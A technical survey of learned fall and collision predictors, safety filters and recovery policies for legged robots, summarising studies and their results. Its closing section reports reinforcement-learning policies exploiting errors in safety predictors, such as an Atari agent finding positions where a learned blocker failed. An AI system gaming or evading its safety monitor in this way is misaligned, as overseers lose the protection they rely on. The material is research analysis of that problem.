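A fall critic can also help without controlling the robot. *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion* (Ovinnikov, Sutter and colleagues, 2026) uses one to decide which situations a simulated robot should practise more often. The critic predicts a range of possible future safety costs, which include excessive tilt, legs folded too close to the body, and contact by the thighs or shins. Training then favours terrain and disturbances for which the worst part of that range is high. The task reward stays the same, and the team discards the critic before putting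 the policy on the robot.

In simulation, the critic predicted danger fairly well. In the 10% of states with the highest scores, the rate of body collisions within the next two seconds was 6.9 times the average. Its false alarms also do less harm than a trigger's, because they only lead to some unnecessary practice.

In hardware tests, an ANYmal robot climbed and descended a staircase 50 times with each of two policies. Its shins hit the stairs in 33 of the 50 trials with the ordinary policy and in none with the new one, so the new policy's true collision rate is probably below 6 percent per trial. In a separate test, the team trained three policies with each method and had the robot cross a 25 cm step 100 times with each policy. Shin collisions occurred in an average of 10.7 crossings per 100 with the new method, 25.7 with ordinary training, and 29.0 with a method that chose terrain by how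 quickly the robot was improving.

On that step, however, the robot scuffed its feet 29.0 times per 100 crossings, compared with 14.3 for the method based on improvement. The critic's safety cost did not include foot contact, and Ovinnikov and colleagues suggest that training moved some of the contact from the shins to the feet.

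## Collision predictors for running quadrupeds

A robot can detect a fall from its own height and tilt, but it has to see an obstacle to avoid it, and at running speed it has little time to react. In *Agile But Safe*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a collision predictor for a Unitree Go1 that runs at up to 3.1 m/s. Their task policy heads for a goal as fast as it can and avoids many obstacles on its own, because it was penalized for collisions during training. The predictor estimates whether the policy will reach the goal without a collision. If it predicts that the policy won't, a recovery policy takes over.

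All training took place in simulation, so the hardware trials show how well the finished system transfers to a real robot, but not whether it can protect a robot that is still learning.

### The reach-avoid value

The predictor is a neural network that estimates a reach-avoid value, V. This value is zero or negative if the task policy will reach the goal without a collision on the way, and positive if it won't. (The latent safety filters on the Franka arm use the opposite sign.) V combines two measurements:

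- ζ is 1 during a collision and −1 otherwise. A collision means any contact by the body, thighs or shins, or a foot hitting something sideways.
- l is tanh(log(d/0.5)), where d is the distance to the goal in metres. It is positive beyond half a metre and negative closer in.

The value of each state depends on the value of the next one:

$$V(s_t)=\max\big\{\zeta(s_t),\;\min\{l(s_t),\,V(s_{t+1})\}\big\}$$

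The minimum is low if the robot is at the goal now or will get there later, and the maximum lets a collision override both. In an invented example, the robot is 5 m, then 1 m, then 0.25 m from the goal, so l is 0.98, 0.6 and −0.6. Without a collision, V is −0.6 at all three points. If the robot hits something at the second point, V is 1 there and 0.98 at the first, so the network should raise an alarm at 5 m.

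During training, the network learns to match this target:

$$\hat V^{\text{target}}=\gamma\max\big\{\zeta(s_t),\min\{l(s_t),\hat V^{\text{old}}(s_{t+1})\}\big\}+(1-\gamma)\max\{l(s_t),\zeta(s_t)\}$$

Here V̂ᵒˡᵈ is the network from the previous round of training. The second term treats the episode as if it ended at step t, which makes repeated updates converge to a single solution. This term has almost no weight because γ is 0.999999, so a distant failure counts almost as much as a near one, as in the latent safety filters.

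He and colleagues set V̂ᵒˡᵈ to infinity after the last step of an episode. A robot that has not reached the goal by then gets a positive value, so an alarm can mean either that the robot will collide or that it will get stuck.

The definition excludes everything that happens after the robot reaches the goal, even a collision. *Winning a Won Game* addresses this in two stages. It first finds the goal states from which the robot can stay safe, then counts the goal as reached only when the robot is in one of those states.

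### Why the value belongs to one policy

The next state in the formula is the one that the task policy's own action leads to. When V is positive, a different policy may therefore still be able to save the robot, whereas an alarm from a latent safety filter means that failure is unavoidable.

This also simplifies training, because the network can learn from recordings of the finished task policy. He and colleagues recorded 200,000 simulated episodes, each with up to eight cylindrical obstacles. The network's inputs were the robot's velocity and turning rates, the position of the goal, and the distance to the nearest obstacle along 11 horizontal rays. Recording and training together took about 40 minutes on one graphics card.

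Any change to the task policy can make the predictor inaccurate until engineers refit the predictor. *One Filter to Deploy Them All* (Lin, Peng and Bansal, 2024) also objects that a weak task policy leads to unnecessary alarms. In a simulated dead end, the predictor interrupted the robot in places where a better policy could have continued safely.

### Softening the collision labels

With the original labels, ζ jumps from −1 to 1 in a single step when the robot hits something. He et al. found that a network trained on these labels missed many collisions, so they relabelled the last ten steps of each run that ended in a collision as −0.8, −0.6 and so on, up to 1.

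Maps of the network's output at different positions around three obstacles show the effect. With the original labels, the network missed the danger at the sides of the obstacles and predicted pockets of low risk directly in front of them. This is probably because only a few centimetres separate a hit from a near miss at the side of an obstacle, so almost identical inputs have opposite labels and the network averages them.

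In simulation, the robot collided in 21.7 percent of episodes without the predictor, 14.7 percent with the original labels and 5.7 percent with the softened ones. More than half of the reduction came from relabelling. The softened labels also made the robot more cautious, and its average speed on successful runs fell from 2.27 to 2.08 m/s.

### From an alarm to a safe velocity

The recovery policy takes over when the network's output is −0.05 or higher, which leaves a small margin for errors.

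The robot then searches for a safer velocity, made up of a forward speed, a sideways speed and a turning rate. The network scores each candidate as if the robot were already moving that way from its current position. Among the candidates that score below −0.05, the robot looks for the one that would bring it closest to the goal after 0.05 seconds. The search starts from the current velocity and takes at most five steps of gradient descent, which is fast enough to run on the robot.

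The recovery policy only has to match the chosen velocity as quickly as possible. It was trained from starting speeds of up to 5.5 m/s, and the robot may put its knees on the ground to brake. Control returns to the task policy once the network's output for the robot's real state drops below −0.05.

This search has two weaknesses. The robot needs time to change velocity, so it may hit the obstacle before reaching a velocity that the network correctly scored as safe. The network also learned only from states that the task policy visited, so its scores for other velocities are less reliable. The search could return a velocity that the network wrongly scores as safe, much as the planner built by Wilcox and colleagues exploited errors in its safe-set classifier.

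In simulation, the collision rate stayed between 4.3 and 5.8 percent as the threshold varied from −0.001 to −0.1. This suggests that in most of the remaining collisions, either the network's score was well below the threshold or the recovery policy took over but did not prevent the collision.

### Results in simulation

He and colleagues tested the system with eight obstacles in a 5.5 by 4 m area, a much denser layout than most in training. They trained three policies with each method and ran each policy for 10,000 episodes. The table includes a slower version of the task policy, trained with half the reward for speed, and a policy trained with a Lagrangian penalty for collisions.

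| Method in simulation | Reached goal | Collided | Ran out of time | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task policy alone | 77.3% | 21.7% | 1.0% | 2.39 m/s |
| Slower task policy alone | 83.2% | 15.5% | 1.3% | 2.04 m/s |
| Lagrangian policy | 77.4% | 9.1% | 13.5% | 1.41 m/s |
| Task policy with predictor | 79.1% | 5.7% | 15.2% | 2.08 m/s |

The predictor prevented more collisions than slowing the robot down would have. The slower task policy ran at nearly the same average speed as the robot with the predictor but collided almost three times as often.

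However, the predictor hardly increased the share of runs that reached the goal. Collisions fell by 16 percentage points, while runs that timed out rose by 14. He and colleagues say the robot can easily get stuck where dense obstacles form a dead end. Getting stuck is usually better than crashing, but someone may still have to fetch the robot.

Lin and colleagues found a much smaller benefit in their own simulations. With the same task policy, the robot collided in 25 of 100 trials without the predictor and 20 of 100 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their obstacles had radii of up to 1 m, but the predictor was trained on cylinders with a 40 cm radius. They also varied the robot's load and the floor's grip. The predictor was a competitor to their own method.

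### Obstacles that the camera misses

In simulation, the predictor receives 11 exact distances to the obstacles. The real Go1 has only a depth camera, so another neural network estimates these distances from the camera's images. He and colleagues trained this network on about 250,000 simulated images. They blurred some, added noise and erased patches, because real depth images are much noisier than simulated ones.

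Even on test images, the network's typical error was about 0.18 on a logarithmic scale. If the logarithms are natural, an obstacle 2 m away would typically appear to be 1.7 to 2.4 m away. A larger network was slightly more accurate but took 14 milliseconds per image instead of 9, and the team chose the faster one.

The task policy and the predictor both use these estimated distances, so one error can make both fail. If the camera network misses a box, the task policy may steer the robot toward it while the predictor treats the path as clear. Even a perfect value network would miss this failure. The real robot's only collision in those trials happened in a dim corridor because the camera network did not detect an object.

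The rays also cover only the 90 degrees in front of the robot. The recovery policy can move the robot backwards and sideways, where it has no information about obstacles. He and colleagues suggest adding more cameras around the body.

The policies also had trouble with unfamiliar shapes because they had trained only with cylinders. The team therefore randomly shortened some of the simulated distances to objects beyond the goal. Without this change, the real robot sometimes trembled next to walls.

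### Trials on the real robot

He and colleagues ran the Go1 in the dim corridor, in a hall with furniture and on an outdoor playground with few obstacles. With the predictor, the robot succeeded in 9 or 10 of 10 trials at each site. The task policy alone was faster but collided more often, and the Lagrangian policy was slower and less safe than the robot with the predictor. If three of the 30 trials with the predictor failed, the true failure rate could be as high as 24 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

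The team also filmed the robot dodging people, a stroller and moving bins, running on icy snow, and carrying a 12 kg load. These demonstrations do not measure how often the system fails.

Lin and colleagues later tested the same task policy and predictor on their own Go1, in a course of walls and round obstacles. In half the trials, they laid an oil-soaked tarp in front of the first obstacle. They compared the predictor against their own filter and against no protection.

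| Protection for the same task policy | Successes on a normal floor | Successes on a slippery floor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Predictor from He and colleagues | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Filter from Lin and colleagues | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The task policy was already so reliable on the normal floor that ten trials could not show any benefit from the predictor. On the slippery floor, the predictor's alarms came too late, and the robot slid into the obstacle. The value network has no input that describes the floor, so it cannot adjust for a longer stopping distance.

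The filter from Lin and colleagues estimates the effect of the floor by comparing the robot's recent movement with the prediction of a simple model in which the robot steers like a car. When the difference is larger, the filter allows for larger disturbances and intervenes earlier. Its value function assumes the best possible steering instead of one policy's behaviour, so it works with different walking controllers without retraining. Across five controllers, the robot succeeded in 47 of 50 trials on a normal floor and 40 of 50 on a slippery one, compared with 19 and 2 without a filter.

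This protection made the robot slower. In simulation, the filter was active 59 percent of the time and the robot averaged 1.22 m/s, compared with 3 percent and 2.03 m/s for the predictor from He and colleagues. The filter also reacts with a delay when the floor changes. In narrow corridors, Lin and colleagues had to switch off the filter's safety margin for network errors and ignore obstacles outside a 90-degree cone in front of the robot.

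### Gameplay filters

A robot can also predict failure by running a physics simulator while it moves. In *Gameplay Filters*, Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues (2024) used this method to prevent falls on two quadrupeds, a Ghost Robotics Spirit S40 and a Unitree Go2. Their filter uses no camera and does not detect obstacles.

The filter uses two policies trained against each other in simulation. A recovery policy tries to bring the robot into a low, stable stance, while an adversary pushes the robot's body with up to 50 newtons to make it fall. About 3.5 times a second, the filter simulates the next three seconds. The walking controller supplies the first action and the recovery policy supplies the rest, with the adversary pushing throughout. If the simulated robot reaches the stable stance without falling, the walking controller keeps control of the real robot. Otherwise, the recovery policy takes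 over.

An alarm from a gameplay filter means that the recovery policy might soon be unable to save the robot, while an alarm from the Go1's predictor means that the task policy is heading for failure. Each gameplay alarm comes with a simulated fall that engineers can inspect. Nguyen and colleagues argue that this rules out false alarms, because the simulation proves that some allowed push would cause a fall. But the robot may never receive that push, so many of these alarms could still interrupt a controller that would not have failed.

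They tested the filter by pulling the robots with a rope and by walking the S40 over a slope and foam mounds, although training had used only flat ground. They compared it with a filter that used the learned critic's score directly. Neither robot's walking controller was learned.

| Hardware test | Gameplay filter | Critic filter | No filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| S40, runs with rope pulls and no fall | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
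| S40, individual pulls withstood | 53 of 56 | 22 of 28 | 6 of 16 |
| S40, runs on uneven ground and no fall | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Go2, runs with rope pulls and no fall | 8 of 10 | Not tested | 0 of 10 |

The result was clearest on uneven ground, where a difference this large in favour of the gameplay filter would occur by chance about 2 percent of the time if the two filters were equally good. The critic filter intervened in 22 percent of time steps there but did not reduce falls compared with using no filter. Nguyen and colleagues say that the critic was often unreliable or too cautious. They also warn that the hardware comparisons are rough because nobody can repeat a pull exactly.

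On the Go2, the manufacturer's walking controller stayed upright in 7 of 10 runs without a filter. The gameplay filter therefore made a weak hand-written controller about as robust as the manufacturer's.

In simulation, the robot avoided falling in only 3 percent of 1,000 games against a new adversary trained specifically to defeat the gameplay filter, compared with 84 to 89 percent under random pushes. A person's pulls on a rope are probably more like random pushes than like the trained adversary's, so the hardware results may overstate how well the filter handles the worst pushes it is meant to withstand. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the filter should not be the only protection on a robot whose failure would be unacceptable.

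Simulating the future also takes time. At 3.5 decisions a second, a robot running at 3 m/s would cover nearly 0.9 m between decisions. Most of the delay came from the wireless link to an external computer, so running the filter on the robot could shorten it.

### Later systems on real quadrupeds

*Shield-Loco* (2026) uses simulation to predict collisions. Its filter simulates a Go2's next five footsteps three times a second and keeps the robot from stepping on objects such as phones, packages and cables. The walking policy runs 50 times a second and does not wait for the filter, so slow planning cannot make the robot unstable, but it can leave the robot following an outdated plan. This matters more when obstacles move.

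He et al. trained their value network only with stationary obstacles, and they warn that the robot may be unable to avoid anything that moves faster than the robot can under its recovery policy. *UEREBot* (2026) simulated a quadruped that ducks or jumps away from approaching objects. Every method it tested avoided fewer objects as the objects' speed increased.

In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a Go2 against a person in a touchdown game, where the attacker must get past the defender to reach the end of a small field. They trained a safety filter against a simulated opponent, using the method from *MAGICS*. The task policy then learned the game in simulation with the filter correcting its actions, and the same filter stayed on when the real robot played.

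In the hardware tests, the robot feinted past the person to score and followed quick changes of direction when defending. Policies trained without a filter ran off the field, fell over or collided with the person. Wu and colleagues prove that a perfect filter does not make a player easier to beat if both players make only safe moves.

The failure label covers only collisions that the robot starts. In the simulated version with two robots, the one moving faster towards the other is considered at fault. This rule is reasonable for a game, but it gives the filter less training signal for avoiding a person who runs into the robot.

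## Fall predictors for humanoid robots

A recovery policy can often keep a quadruped on its feet when it loses its balance, but many humanoid falls are harder to prevent because humanoids are taller and have only two feet. SafeFall, which Meng and colleagues built for the Unitree G1 humanoid, is designed to make falls less damaging instead. A learned predictor runs alongside an ordinary walking policy. When the predictor classifies the robot as falling, a second policy takes over to land the robot on its sturdier parts.

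### How SafeFall labels a fall

The predictor is a small recurrent neural network, so it uses information from earlier sensor readings in each new decision. Fifty times a second, it receives the tilt of the pelvis, the body's rotation speed, and the angle and speed of every joint. It has no camera or force sensors.

Its training data came from 81,920 simulated runs of the walking policy. Meng and colleagues disturbed each run with one to three problems they had seen on hardware, such as pushes, slips, trips, noisy sensors and control delays. A simple rule then labelled each fall by working backwards from the moment of impact:

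- The first two-thirds of the recording counts as safe.
- The last 0.1 seconds counts as falling.
- Everything in between is ambiguous, and training ignores it.

In a 3-second recording, for example, the first 2 seconds are labeled safe, the next 0.9 seconds ambiguous and the last 0.1 seconds falling. The safe part can include stumbles that the robot recovered from, which should teach the network not to raise an alarm at every wobble.

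This rule makes hand labelling unnecessary, but it cannot determine whether a fall was avoidable. Meng and colleagues describe their alarm as a sign of an unavoidable fall, but the labels record only that one walking policy fell, and another policy might have prevented the fall. In Ju and colleagues' simulations of flips under the strongest disturbances, the original policy completed only 15 percent of flips, while their abort policy reached a stable stance from 62 percent of the states in which it took over.

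### Lead time against false alarms

The table shows how the labels affect the predictor in simulation. The false-alarm rate is the share of stable states that the network classifies as falling, and the lead time is the time from the first alarm to impact.

| States labelled as falling | Ambiguous states | False alarms | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 0.1 s | Ignored | 0.04% | 0.29 s |
| Last 0.2 s | Ignored | 0.06% | 0.41 s |
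| Last 0.4 s | Ignored | 0.16% | 0.70 s |
| Last 0.2 s | Labelled safe | 0.35% | 0.18 s |
| Last third of the recording | Labelled falling | 4.1% | 1.22 s |

In the first three rows, the alarm comes before the labelled falling phase, probably because training never penalises an alarm during the ambiguous stretch. The lead time is much shorter when those states count as safe, which supports this explanation.

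The paper's text links the 0.41-second lead time to the 0.1-second label, but its table links it to the 0.2-second label. The false-alarm rate in the conclusion, 0.06 percent, also matches the 0.2-second row. If the real robot used the 0.1-second label, as the method description suggests, the lead time in the table is only 0.29 seconds.

In *ReLoco*, Fu, Hu and colleagues (2026) timed 30 falls of a 64.5 kg Tiangong 3.0 humanoid after kicks. The robot took 0.96 seconds on average to go from the kick to lying on the ground, and 0.71 seconds when it fell sideways. An alarm 0.41 seconds before impact would give the landing policy roughly half of such a fall to act.

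At a false-alarm rate of 0.06 percent, the predictor would wrongly flag about 18 states in ten minutes of stable movement, if the test data are representative. These could cause as many as 18 unnecessary falls if they are isolated, but only one if they all occur during the same stumble, because the first would already have started a protective fall. Meng and colleagues do not report false alarms per hour of walking, which would show how often the robot falls unnecessarily.

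### How many falls the predictor misses

Meng and colleagues do not report a missed-fall rate either. The average lead time cannot replace one, because they do not explain how a fall without an alarm would affect the average.

The best available figures for SafeFall's predictor come from other teams' versions of it. Ju and colleagues retrained it on simulated front flips and allowed false alarms in at most 1 percent of stable episodes. Depending on the labels, it missed 14 to 21 percent of falls and gave an average lead time of 0.21 to 0.32 seconds. Their own predictor missed 8 percent, with an average lead time of 0.42 seconds. Ju, Peters and Arenz found similar miss rates when they rebuilt SafeFall's predictor for a simulated quadruped. Both teams were comparing it with their own methods, and SafeFall was designed for walking humanoids, so its miss rate in walking could be lower.

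### A reward based on what is expensive to break

The landing policy learns from penalties for contact forces, forces inside the joints and excessive joint torques. The contact penalty is

$$P=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i w_i e_i+0.3\,\max_i\,(w_i e_i),\qquad e_i=\max(0,\;f_i-m_i g)$$

where N is the number of body parts in contact, f is the contact force on a part and mg is that part's weight. The vulnerability weight w is 1,000 for the head and hands, 1 for parts such as the shins and shoulders, and 0.5 for parts such as the torso, thighs and elbows. One newton of excess force on the head therefore costs as much as 2,000 newtons on the torso.

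If the robot lands on its torso alone, with 2,000 newtons of excess force, the penalty is 1,000 + 300, or 1,300. If the robot spreads the same force equally between its torso and an elbow, the penalty halves to 650. If its head also hits the ground with 10 newtons of excess force, the penalty rises to about 6,700.

Meng and colleagues based the weights on replacement cost and on how much the robot needs each part. They did not measure the force that breaks a hand or a camera, so the reward is still a proxy for damage, like the force limits used for robot arms.

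Training had two stages. In the first, the simulated robot had a simplified body shape and started in random poses just above the ground. In the second, it had its full collision shape, and some falls started from states the predictor had classified as unsafe. Contact with protected parts dropped from 43 percent after the first stage to 0.7 percent after the second. The realistic starting states may explain much of this improvement, but their effect is hard to isolate because the body shape also changed.

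### Simulated landings and real ones

The main results come from more than 5,000 simulated falls. One baseline was damping mode, a hand-coded fallback in which the motors resist movement but do not hold a position, so the robot sinks to the ground.

| Behaviour during a simulated fall | Peak contact force | Peak joint torque | Contact with protected parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the walking policy | 4,036 N | 613 N·m | 99% |
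| Hold the standing pose | 3,132 N | 402 N·m | 82% |
| Damping mode | 3,138 N | 304 N·m | 56% |
| SafeFall's landing policy | 1,279 N | 132 N·m | 0.7% |

Meng and colleagues report that the landing policy reduces contact force by 68.3 percent and joint torque by 78.4 percent compared with a robot that keeps trying to walk while it falls. Compared with damping mode, the reductions are 59 and 57 percent.

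On the real G1, the peak impulse over 100 milliseconds (force added up over that time) was 286.1 newton-seconds with SafeFall and 367.1 in damping mode, a reduction of 22.1 percent. This is broadly in line with simulation, where SafeFall reduced peak impulse by 18 percent relative to damping mode, although that figure covers a single simulation step. The roughly three times larger reduction also reported in simulation is not directly comparable with the hardware result, because it used a different measure and comparison. The paper does not report how many real falls the hardware result covers.

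The team pushed the robot from several directions, made it step off a 30 cm platform and tripped it while it ran at 3 m/s. In the controlled push tests, gentle pushes caused no false alarms and strong pushes triggered the landing policy. Pushes that the robot could barely withstand would be a harder test of the predictor.

When Meng and colleagues switched to a walking policy with a different gait, they had to retrain the predictor because the robot's normal movements had changed. The landing policy worked without retraining and roughly halved peak contact and joint forces compared with damping mode. They tested the switch only in simulation.

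### Landing tests without a learned trigger

In another study on a real G1, *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Lyu and Wang (2025) pushed the robot while it walked in place and switched to the falling policy at the same moment. The robot did not have to predict the fall, so the policy had almost the whole fall to prepare for impact. The robot braced itself successfully, but the experiment did not test whether a learned trigger would have reacted in time.

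Their policy also made the robot fall differently than SafeFall does. The robot used its arms as a triangular brace to keep its head, torso and pelvis off the ground, which increased the force on its wrists in simulation. SafeFall protects the hands and treats the torso as sturdy, so in a sideways fall the robot lands on its torso. How the robot falls depends largely on which parts the designers choose to protect. Neither team tested which landing breaks fewer parts over repeated falls.

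The reward can also produce dangerous landings. When Shi and colleagues first tried rewarding a simulated robot directly for bracing with its arms, it pushed its arms straight against the ground, which would probably have broken a real robot's joints.

In *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether falls broke a 42 kg PM01 humanoid, with and without a covering of soft pads that stiffen on impact. Without the pads, one or two dynamic falls cracked housings, damaged circuit boards or jammed motors. With the pads, the robot completed more than 30 falls in a row without visible damage or loss of function.

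The pads work without an alarm, so they still help when a predictor misses a fall. They also work after a power failure, when no landing policy can move the motors. However, they left the cameras exposed. Wang and colleagues also trained a landing policy that steered falls towards the robot's thickly padded knees, but they describe no learned trigger for it.

### Predicting falls early enough to prevent them

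In *Standing Tall*, Prabhakaran, Grizzle and Mungai (2025) used a fall predictor to keep Digit, a humanoid robot about 1.6 m tall and weighing 48 kg, upright. While Digit stood still, a neural network processed the latest ten samples of its movement 40 times a second. When the network predicted a fall, the manufacturer's controller, which includes a fall-prevention strategy, took over.

*Fall Prediction for Bipedal Robots* (2023), which introduced the predictor, aimed for a lead time of at least 0.2 seconds to match the needs of reflex-like recovery methods. In simulation, the average lead time was 1.17 seconds, there were no false alarms, and the handover prevented 97 percent of the falls that would otherwise have happened.

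Prabhakaran and colleagues pushed a real Digit robot with a pole. The predictor raised an alarm in four of eight sudden pushes and three of six gradual ones, although the paper reports a total of 13 tests, not 14. The false-alarm rate is unknown because the recovery controller took over at every alarm. The average lead time of 1.04 seconds was the network's prediction, not a measurement.

These tests relied on hand-coded and physical protections. A slack cable connected Digit to a gantry, and motor power shut off when the system detected a fall. The team also avoided pushing the middle of the robot's back, where a push could have damaged its computer.

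### Can the robot still stop safely?

Cutting the power usually stops an industrial arm, but it makes a humanoid fall over. Two studies from 2026 therefore predict whether an emergency stop would succeed.

In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) recorded a real G1 humanoid carrying objects from a conveyor. They loaded the states into a simulator and ran a stopping policy from each one to see whether the robot would fall or hit something. On five new recordings from the real robot, their predictor correctly classified 94.1 percent of unsafe states and 70.0 percent of safe ones.

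The simulator provided the labels, so these error rates do not measure how often a real stop would fail, and they leave out failures that the simulator does not reproduce. Sun and colleagues argue that accuracy above 99 percent on unsafe states would meet SIL 2, an industrial safety standard. With a stricter threshold, their predictor reached 99.4 percent in simulation but misclassified 38 percent of safe states.

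Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, trained two predictors for a G1. One estimates the probability that a learned stopping policy will succeed. The other estimates a reach-avoid value, as on the running Go1, but with standing still as the goal and falling as the failure. The robot attempts to stop only if both predictors have given safe scores for five steps in a row. Otherwise, it enters damping mode.

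In simulation, the system approved 31 of the 797 stops that would have failed (3.9 percent) and rejected 9.7 percent of those that would have succeeded. A SafeFall-style predictor approved 61 to 83 percent of the failing stops. A robot may look stable when the stop command arrives and fall only because it tries to stop, and SafeFall's labels cannot teach a network to predict that. The predictor's error rate here therefore doesn't measure how many ordinary falls it would miss.

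Better prediction did not reduce severe impacts, because the fallback, damping mode, also caused damage. In simulation, Long and colleagues recorded catastrophic damage in 1.69 percent of episodes with their full system, 1.42 percent when the robot always tried to stop, and 5.43 percent when it always used damping mode. The predictors switched the robot to damping mode in most of the stops that would have failed, but this appears to have cancelled out the benefit. The team suggests replacing damping mode with a landing policy such as SafeFall's.

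The paper also reports 150 stop attempts on a real G1, 30 for each of five movements. Each stop was triggered near the movement's most dangerous moment. The hardest movement led to 28 failures, and the three easiest led to five in total. For the remaining movement, the paper lists one failure in 30 but also gives a failure rate of 50 percent, so the total number of failures is unclear.

Long and colleagues did not record the robot's pose in these trials and inferred falls from the predictors' own output, so a fall that the predictors scored as safe would have counted as a successful stop. The trials support the ranking of easy and hard movements, but they cannot provide an independent error rate for the predictors.

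### From prediction to landing on one robot

Ju and colleagues tested prediction and recovery together on a real LimX Oli humanoid doing side flips. One predictor estimates whether the flip policy can avoid a fall during the next second. If that estimate is too low, a second predictor estimates whether the abort policy can still land the robot on its feet. If both estimates are too low, the robot switches to a protective fall. It can also do so if an abort starts to fail.

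In simulation, choosing between an abort attempt and a protective fall reduced damage more than always using either one. When every alarm led to an abort attempt, the robot fell in 7.4 percent of episodes but hit its head in 5.0 percent. When every alarm led to a protective fall, it fell in 40.4 percent and hit its head in 2.0 percent. With the full system, it fell in 26.1 percent and hit its head in 1.6 percent.

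In 18 trials on the real robot, the policy in control at the end achieved its aim 15 times, including in 9 of the 10 trials that ended with an abort and 4 of the 6 that ended with a protective fall. With so few trials, the true failure rate could be as high as 38 percent at 95 percent confidence. The team made the alarm more sensitive to test the backups more often, so the trials do not show how often the alarm would interrupt a good flip in normal use.

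### Getting up without a fall predictor

A robot can also recover after a fall without having predicted it. Fu and colleagues trained one policy to walk, run and stand up again, with no trigger and no change of controller. They kicked the real Tiangong 3.0 humanoid 68 times while it was standing, walking or running. It stayed upright 21 times and fell 38 times with the policy still in control. It got up after all 38 of those falls, so the true rate at which it fails to get up is probably below 8 percent.

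The other nine kicks triggered the robot's hardware protection and ended the trial. If those count as failures, the robot recovered from 81 percent of the kicks it did not withstand. The reward for getting up had no term for landing force, so this approach can save a person from lifting the robot without making the fall less damaging.

Most of these methods were designed for open, flat ground. Meng and colleagues warn that SafeFall is not reliable on stairs or ledges because it cannot detect them. In *Unified Perceptive Fall Safety for Humanoids*, Azulay, Xu and colleagues (2026) add a depth camera and train one policy to avoid falls, soften impacts and stand up on varied terrain. They tested the policy on a real G1.

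Obstacles can also prevent the robot from getting up. In *ROOF* (2026), a G1 stood up in every attempt on open, flat ground but in only 95 of 150 attempts under objects such as boards, boxes and a table. It could push some of them aside or roll out from underneath, but it usually failed when a ladder trapped one of its limbs.

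## How predictor errors change as the policy improves

Meng and colleagues had to retrain SafeFall's predictor when they gave the simulated humanoid a walking policy with a different gait. A policy changes with every update during training, so a predictor that was accurate at the start may not stay accurate.

### Three ways to miss more failures

Drift is one cause of changes in predictor errors. As the policy improves, the robot may move faster or reach places it has never been, where the predictor has no training data. Drift can cause both false alarms and missed failures because it does not consistently bias the predictor in either direction.

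The other two causes are forms of exploitation, in which training favours the predictor's mistakes. Suppose a robot arm can take two equally dangerous shortcuts past an obstacle, and the predictor detects the danger of only one. When the arm takes that one, the recovery policy takes over and the arm loses time. When it takes the other, it usually gets through and earns the reward. The learning algorithm then makes the second shortcut more common, even if the algorithm never uses the predictor's scores.

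The policy exploits the predictor's errors more directly when the algorithm trains it to lower the predictor's score itself. The algorithm calculates which small change to an action would reduce the score fastest, then adjusts the policy in that direction. The score may fall because the action has become safer or because the predictor is wrong about it.

A policy can exploit even random errors in the predictor. For example, if ten possible actions all have a true risk of 0.10, and the predictor's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.05, the lowest of the ten scores will be about 0.02 on average. A policy that picks the lowest-scoring action will usually pass a risk limit of 0.05, although the true risk is twice that.

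Studies on simulated benchmarks have found this kind of bias. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) found that Lagrangian methods significantly underestimate risk when they learn from data recorded by earlier policies, and then break the safety limit. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) identifies underestimated risk as a key cause of violations during training. Its method adds a cost when the robot returns to regions recorded as dangerous. This bias matters for physical robots because they collect data slowly and have to reuse it.

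The policy can gain only so much by exploiting the predictor's errors, because a real collision usually ends the episode and the robot earns no more reward. The policy is therefore likely to favour risky actions that usually work, or failures that lose little reward.

### What the task policy learns from an alarm

With a score penalty, the policy loses reward in proportion to the predicted risk, even when the score is far below the alarm threshold. Any underestimate of the risk therefore raises its reward proportionally, so this design gives the policy the strongest incentive to exploit the predictor's errors.

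Switching with relabelled actions has no such penalty. The task policy learns only that certain proposals lead to whatever the recovery policy does next. If the recovery policy moves the robot away from its goal, the task policy learns to avoid alarms. But if the recovery policy happens to move the robot towards the goal, the task policy may learn to propose dangerous actions because they trigger the recovery policy.

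In *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yuan and Ren (2023) describe how the task and recovery policies interacted in a simulated robot driving around obstacles. When an obstacle stood between the robot and its goal, the policies pushed in opposite directions and the robot moved back and forth at the edge of the recovery zone, sometimes even after training had finished. When the obstacle was behind the robot, both policies pushed it towards the goal.

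They then switched off the recovery policy to see what the task policy had learned. A policy trained without protection spent an average of 15.8 steps in unsafe states. The policy trained with switching spent 8.0, and it also earned slightly more reward. So the task policy had learned to avoid some unsafe steps itself, but it still depended on the recovery policy to avoid others. Adding a reward for proposing actions similar to the recovery policy's when the risk was high reduced the average further, to between 4.3 and 5.8 steps.

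Penalizing each alarm encourages the policy to avoid alarms even when they don't slow its progress. The policy can escape the penalty by avoiding either danger or detection, since a missed failure brings no extra penalty. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested such a penalty in Atari video games. A person watched the game for 4.5 hours and blocked disastrous actions, and then a neural network trained on those decisions took over. The agent lost some reward for each blocked action.

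In the game Road Runner, the network reduced deaths from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. But after 16 million frames, the agent found a position where the network failed to prevent deaths, and the death rate rose almost to the unprotected level. This looks like exploitation, although drift may have contributed, since a better player would also reach positions that the person had rarely seen. In Pong, the agent only had to stay away from the bottom of the screen. The network blocked every violation there, even by an agent that had been trained to seek them out, which suggests that a simple boundary leaves fewer errors to exploit.

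### When fewer alarms mean more failures

The numbers below are an invented example of a robot before and after training. In this example, every alarm leads to a successful recovery, every missed failure becomes a violation, and there are no false alarms.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous approaches | 1,000 | 300 |
| Alarms | 980 | 240 |
| Missed failures | 20 | 60 |
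| Share of approaches missed | 2% | 20% |

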